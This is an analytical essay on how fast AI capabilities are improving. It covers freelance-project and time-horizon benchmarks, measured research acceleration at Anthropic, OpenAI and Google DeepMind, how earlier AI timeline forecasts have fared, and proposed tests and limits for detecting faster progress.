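Freelance projects are a broader test than programming tasks. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real paid projects, and a model passes a project if its work is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best AI agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

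Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as two other strong models from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which each scored about 21% in Anthropic's table. We can't tell whether this was a jump or part of a steep trend, because we have only a few scores from one year and no earlier trend to compare them with.

The scores don't give a meaningful improvement rate either. The same change can be described as a 16-fold rise in successful projects or a drop of only 40% in failures. A client who can use whatever succeeds may care more about the rise in successes, while an employer who wants to stop hiring freelancers may care more about the drop in failures.

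### Comparing these rates with other technologies

A doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a k of 2.31 in the generalised Moore's law. That is 12 times the average in the patent survey of 1,757 technologies and almost the same as the survey's highest and least reliable estimate, 2.288.

However, a time horizon differs from a quantity like energy per kilogram. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. If a task twice as long required only 41% more ability, a tenfold yearly increase in the time horizon would mean only about a threefold increase in ability. An acceleration in the horizon's growth could also come partly from the scale, if extending the horizon from one day to two is easier than from one minute to two.

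Loss is even harder to convert into an improvement rate, because some of it is unavoidable and nobody knows how much. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 removes a quarter of the avoidable loss if the unavoidable part is 0.5, but half if it is 0.7.

Effort has also grown much faster in AI than in most industries. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or about two doublings, while the horizon now doubles 3.3 times a year. Each doubling of computation has therefore come with roughly a threefold rise in the horizon. That is still a high return, but if budgets grew at the rate usual in other industries, AI's yearly improvement would probably look much less exceptional.

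### Research feedback inside the laboratories

If AI speeds up AI research, the historical rates could soon be out of date. Three leading developers have released evidence on this, and their results differ:

| Company | Measure | Change in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| OpenAI | Its version of Epoch AI's index since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year, against 14 in Epoch AI's own estimate |
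| Google DeepMind | Its own capability index up to October 2026 | No significant change |

OpenAI has published the most detail. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

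METR's formula converts these success rates into rough time horizons. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are taken as the middle of the two ranges, the horizon for 50% success rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of five months. The horizon for 80% success rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents improved much more at completing long tasks occasionally than at completing short ones reliably. These figures are extrapolated from two groups of tasks, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

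In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches a similar figure for reliable work, estimating that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while forecasts based on test scores imply horizons 33 to 41 times as long. A fixed gap of that size would delay a forecast by only about five doublings. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because the horizons for real work are growing more slowly.

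OpenAI's AI agents are doing much more work, but its progress has so far sped up only slightly. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that agents' working time rose 11-fold, from half a working day to 5.7 working days per researcher per day. Yet the company's capability index grew only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate. Specialists at the company said that most of the key ideas behind the latest models still came from people. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), said that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures of activity, because the hardest tasks to automate become the bottlenecks.

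The strongest evidence of feedback comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, AI made Anthropic's progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast.

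Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The tasks that AI speeds up least also limit overall progress, which could explain much of the gap.

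Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the response of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much.

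The published scores also have other possible explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots them and finds that they fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Naam thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by two economists that attributes much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR itself noted that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. I think some real acceleration is likely, but the share that AI caused is much less certain than the headline figure of two suggests.

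Google DeepMind's position is harder to interpret. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

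The two statements can both be true. AI may be supplying the extra research effort that a laboratory needs to keep its pace as ideas get harder to find. AI would then be a major cause of progress, even though progress is no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. But the October report gave measurements and the November remark did not, so the report deserves more weight for now.

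### How earlier forecasts have fared

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson estimated that advanced AI was at least a century away. This estimate can't be conclusively tested before 2119 unless advanced AI arrives sooner, but the evidence since 2019 is strongly against it. Models can already match professionals on two-fifths of the projects in a broad test of freelance work, and even forecasters who expect a long wait now estimate that it will last decades.

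A wrong date doesn't refute Hanson's view that progress comes in many small pieces, but it gives reason to doubt that such progress lets people judge roughly how far along they are, as he expected. Progress was mostly gradual on the available measures, and he still appears to have badly misjudged how far along AI was.

No AI system has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world in a single local leap either, and rivals have often matched each other within days or months. Microsoft recently reported a base model with a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the loss of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The absence of a leap is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he expects progress to look ordinary until a system crosses a threshold. The redactions in METR's study slightly support his view, because they show that a developer can keep some of its most valuable methods from competitors.

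Gradualists who expected continuous but fast progress have made the best predictions so far. Horizons have grown a great deal without a clear ten-year jump. The change with reasoning models and the faster fall in OpenAI's loss fit their view less well, because both broke a trend. Christiano's own test, based on how fast world output doubles, remains open.

Many forecasters who got the shape of progress right underestimated its speed. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

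The scenario *AI 2027* overestimated progress on one measure and underestimated it on another. According to Naam, its fast version had models completing tasks by now that take people months, far longer than the 27 hours METR measured. But thezvi calculates that the research speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario predicted. Research may therefore speed up before models can handle very long tasks by themselves, which would make the length of tasks they can complete a poor guide to when AI starts accelerating its own development.

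### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote that scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters in the update now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

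The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two forecasts are closer than their dates make them look, partly because full automation is harder to achieve than outperforming AI researchers.

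Simple extrapolation shows how much depends on the choice of measure. This is how long each trend would take to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year:

| Starting point in autumn 2026 | Doubling time | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success (27 hours) | 3.6 months | 1.9 years |
| METR's tasks, if the pace of 2019–2025 returned | 7 months | 3.6 years |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success (2.2 hours) | 5 months | 4.1 years |
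| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success (16 minutes) | 19 months | 20 years |

The estimate in the last row is especially fragile because it projects twenty years from a small change over seven months. But it shows that a forecaster can accept the data and still expect a long wait. Someone who thinks automation needs high reliability on messy work can extrapolate to the 2040s. Someone who thinks occasional success is enough, because people or other models can discard the failures, gets a date within about four years. Occasional success may often be enough in research, since a laboratory can run many experiments and keep the best.

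### Tests for a change of pace

Anthropic's threshold for treating research feedback as a serious concern is AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in August the company did not believe it had reached this threshold. METR's central estimate for October is right at the threshold, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true value could be above or below it.

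Such a test also detects faster progress late. As METR (2026) points out in a note on measuring AI's research ability, faster progress becomes visible only after a new model already has the improved abilities. If horizons started doubling twice as fast, after six months they would be 3.2 times as long as the old trend predicted. That is still within the error for a model measured as imprecisely as Claude Opus 4.6, whose upper bound was 5.5 times its central estimate. Measuring several models would give a clearer answer, but by then some of the faster progress would already have happened.

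Experiments on the research process could give earlier warning. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used one task with a clear score, and it compared two AI models instead of AI with no AI. But by repeating it with each new model, METR could see whether the gains were growing before they appeared in the next generation.

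OpenAI proposes that developers agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor them better. It expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68–0.70. At the recent pace, models would reach that range within five or six months of reaching 0.76. OpenAI also thinks AI could produce a rapid series of improvements in training methods as soon as 2027. The limit would apply even if nobody could tell whether people or AI had caused an improvement. It would not catch models that gain abilities without a lower loss, as OpenAI's did between 2023 and 2025.
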